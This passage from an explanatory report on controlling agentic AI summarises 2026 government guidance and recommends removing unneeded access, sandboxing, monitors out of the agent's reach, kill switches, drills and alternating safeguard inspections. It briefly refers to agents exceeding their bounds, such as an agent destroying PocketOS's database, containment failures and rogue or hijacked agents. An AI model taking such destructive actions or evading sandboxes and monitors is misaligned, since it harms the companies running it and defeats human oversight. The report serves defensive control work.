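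Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) followed with guidance in August. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agency called for sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls. A consultant's summary, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026), adds that organisations should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and shouldn't rely on the safety features built into the model. Each agent should have its own identity and a kill switch. A formal version is to replace this interim guidance.

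The most specific advice is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Two of the practices address failures from that summer. One is for developers to test and protect their monitors, and the other is to verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents after an incident. OpenAI's July restart, after only a partial repair, shows why the second is needed.

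Townsend (2026) points out in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all ten practices are voluntary. Johnson (2026) describes October's guidance in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* as the federal government's most detailed on securing the sandboxes used in AI tests. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker tells an agent to take, but a company still needs the same barriers against a hijacked agent.

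Speed also matters against other people's agents. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA issued defensive guidance in December for organisations facing AI-driven attacks.

### An order of work

The safest first step is to remove access that the agent doesn't need. This eliminates a whole branch of the event tree without relying on any safeguard to work during an incident. A credential that could only manage web domains would have saved PocketOS's database without a monitor, a delay or a backup.

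Any access the agent still has needs limits, such as a sandbox, a list of permitted operations, a rate cap or a delay before any irreversible action. The company can then work out the most it could lose before a stop takes effect. If that loss is unacceptable, it has to tighten the limits or respond faster.

Detection comes next and should start with breaches of those bounds, because they produce the clearest alarms. Monitors that judge each command are still needed to catch harm inside the bounds, such as an agent ruining the files it is supposed to edit. Their alerts should travel by a route the agent can't reach, and a different administrator account should control them.

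Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. Carlucci and colleagues studied AI companies' published safety frameworks and found a named role with the power to expand a model's use but none with the power to reduce it. Companies may have given someone that power without saying so, but an on-call engineer needs to know who has it.

A drill shows whether the stop works and how long it takes. Staff can have a harmless test agent use the false password, then measure the time until all its copies, helpers and scheduled jobs have stopped. Some drills should happen at night, and the company should base its caps on the slowest result. A few successful drills are weak evidence that the procedure is reliable, because one that fails 26% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about one time in twenty.

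A company that already runs an agent with wide access should instead start by making sure it can stop the agent, because sorting out years of credentials may take weeks.

Both kinds of safeguard need regular inspection. Between June 1992 and June 1993, Marriott inspected 275 of its American hotels and reported the results to the NIST workshop. For each kind of fault, the table shows how many hotels had at least one.

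| Fault | Hotels |
|---|---|
| Closed sprinkler valve for a floor or zone | 5 |
| Faulty switch for reporting a closed valve | 64 |
| Smoke detector that did not work | 50 |
| Door blocked open or fitted with a stop to hold it open | 50 |

Faulty valve switches were far more common than closed valves, so devices that monitor safeguards need checking too. To test an agent's sandbox, a program inside it can try a forbidden connection every few minutes and raise an alarm if the connection succeeds. Another program can send the monitor a harmless imitation of an attack and check that an alert reaches a person. Carlucci and colleagues suggest also tracking how many exceptions to the sandbox exist, how old they are, and how long staff take to act on an alert.

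Manual inspections work better when they alternate. If a company checks its barrier and its monitor every two weeks, checking them in alternate weeks instead of on the same day reduces the average chance that both are faulty by about three-eighths. This assumes that faults arise independently at a steady rate and that only an inspection reveals them. Having different people do the two checks also makes it less likely that one misunderstanding will leave both safeguards broken. Whatever the schedule, an extra inspection is needed before a new model starts work.
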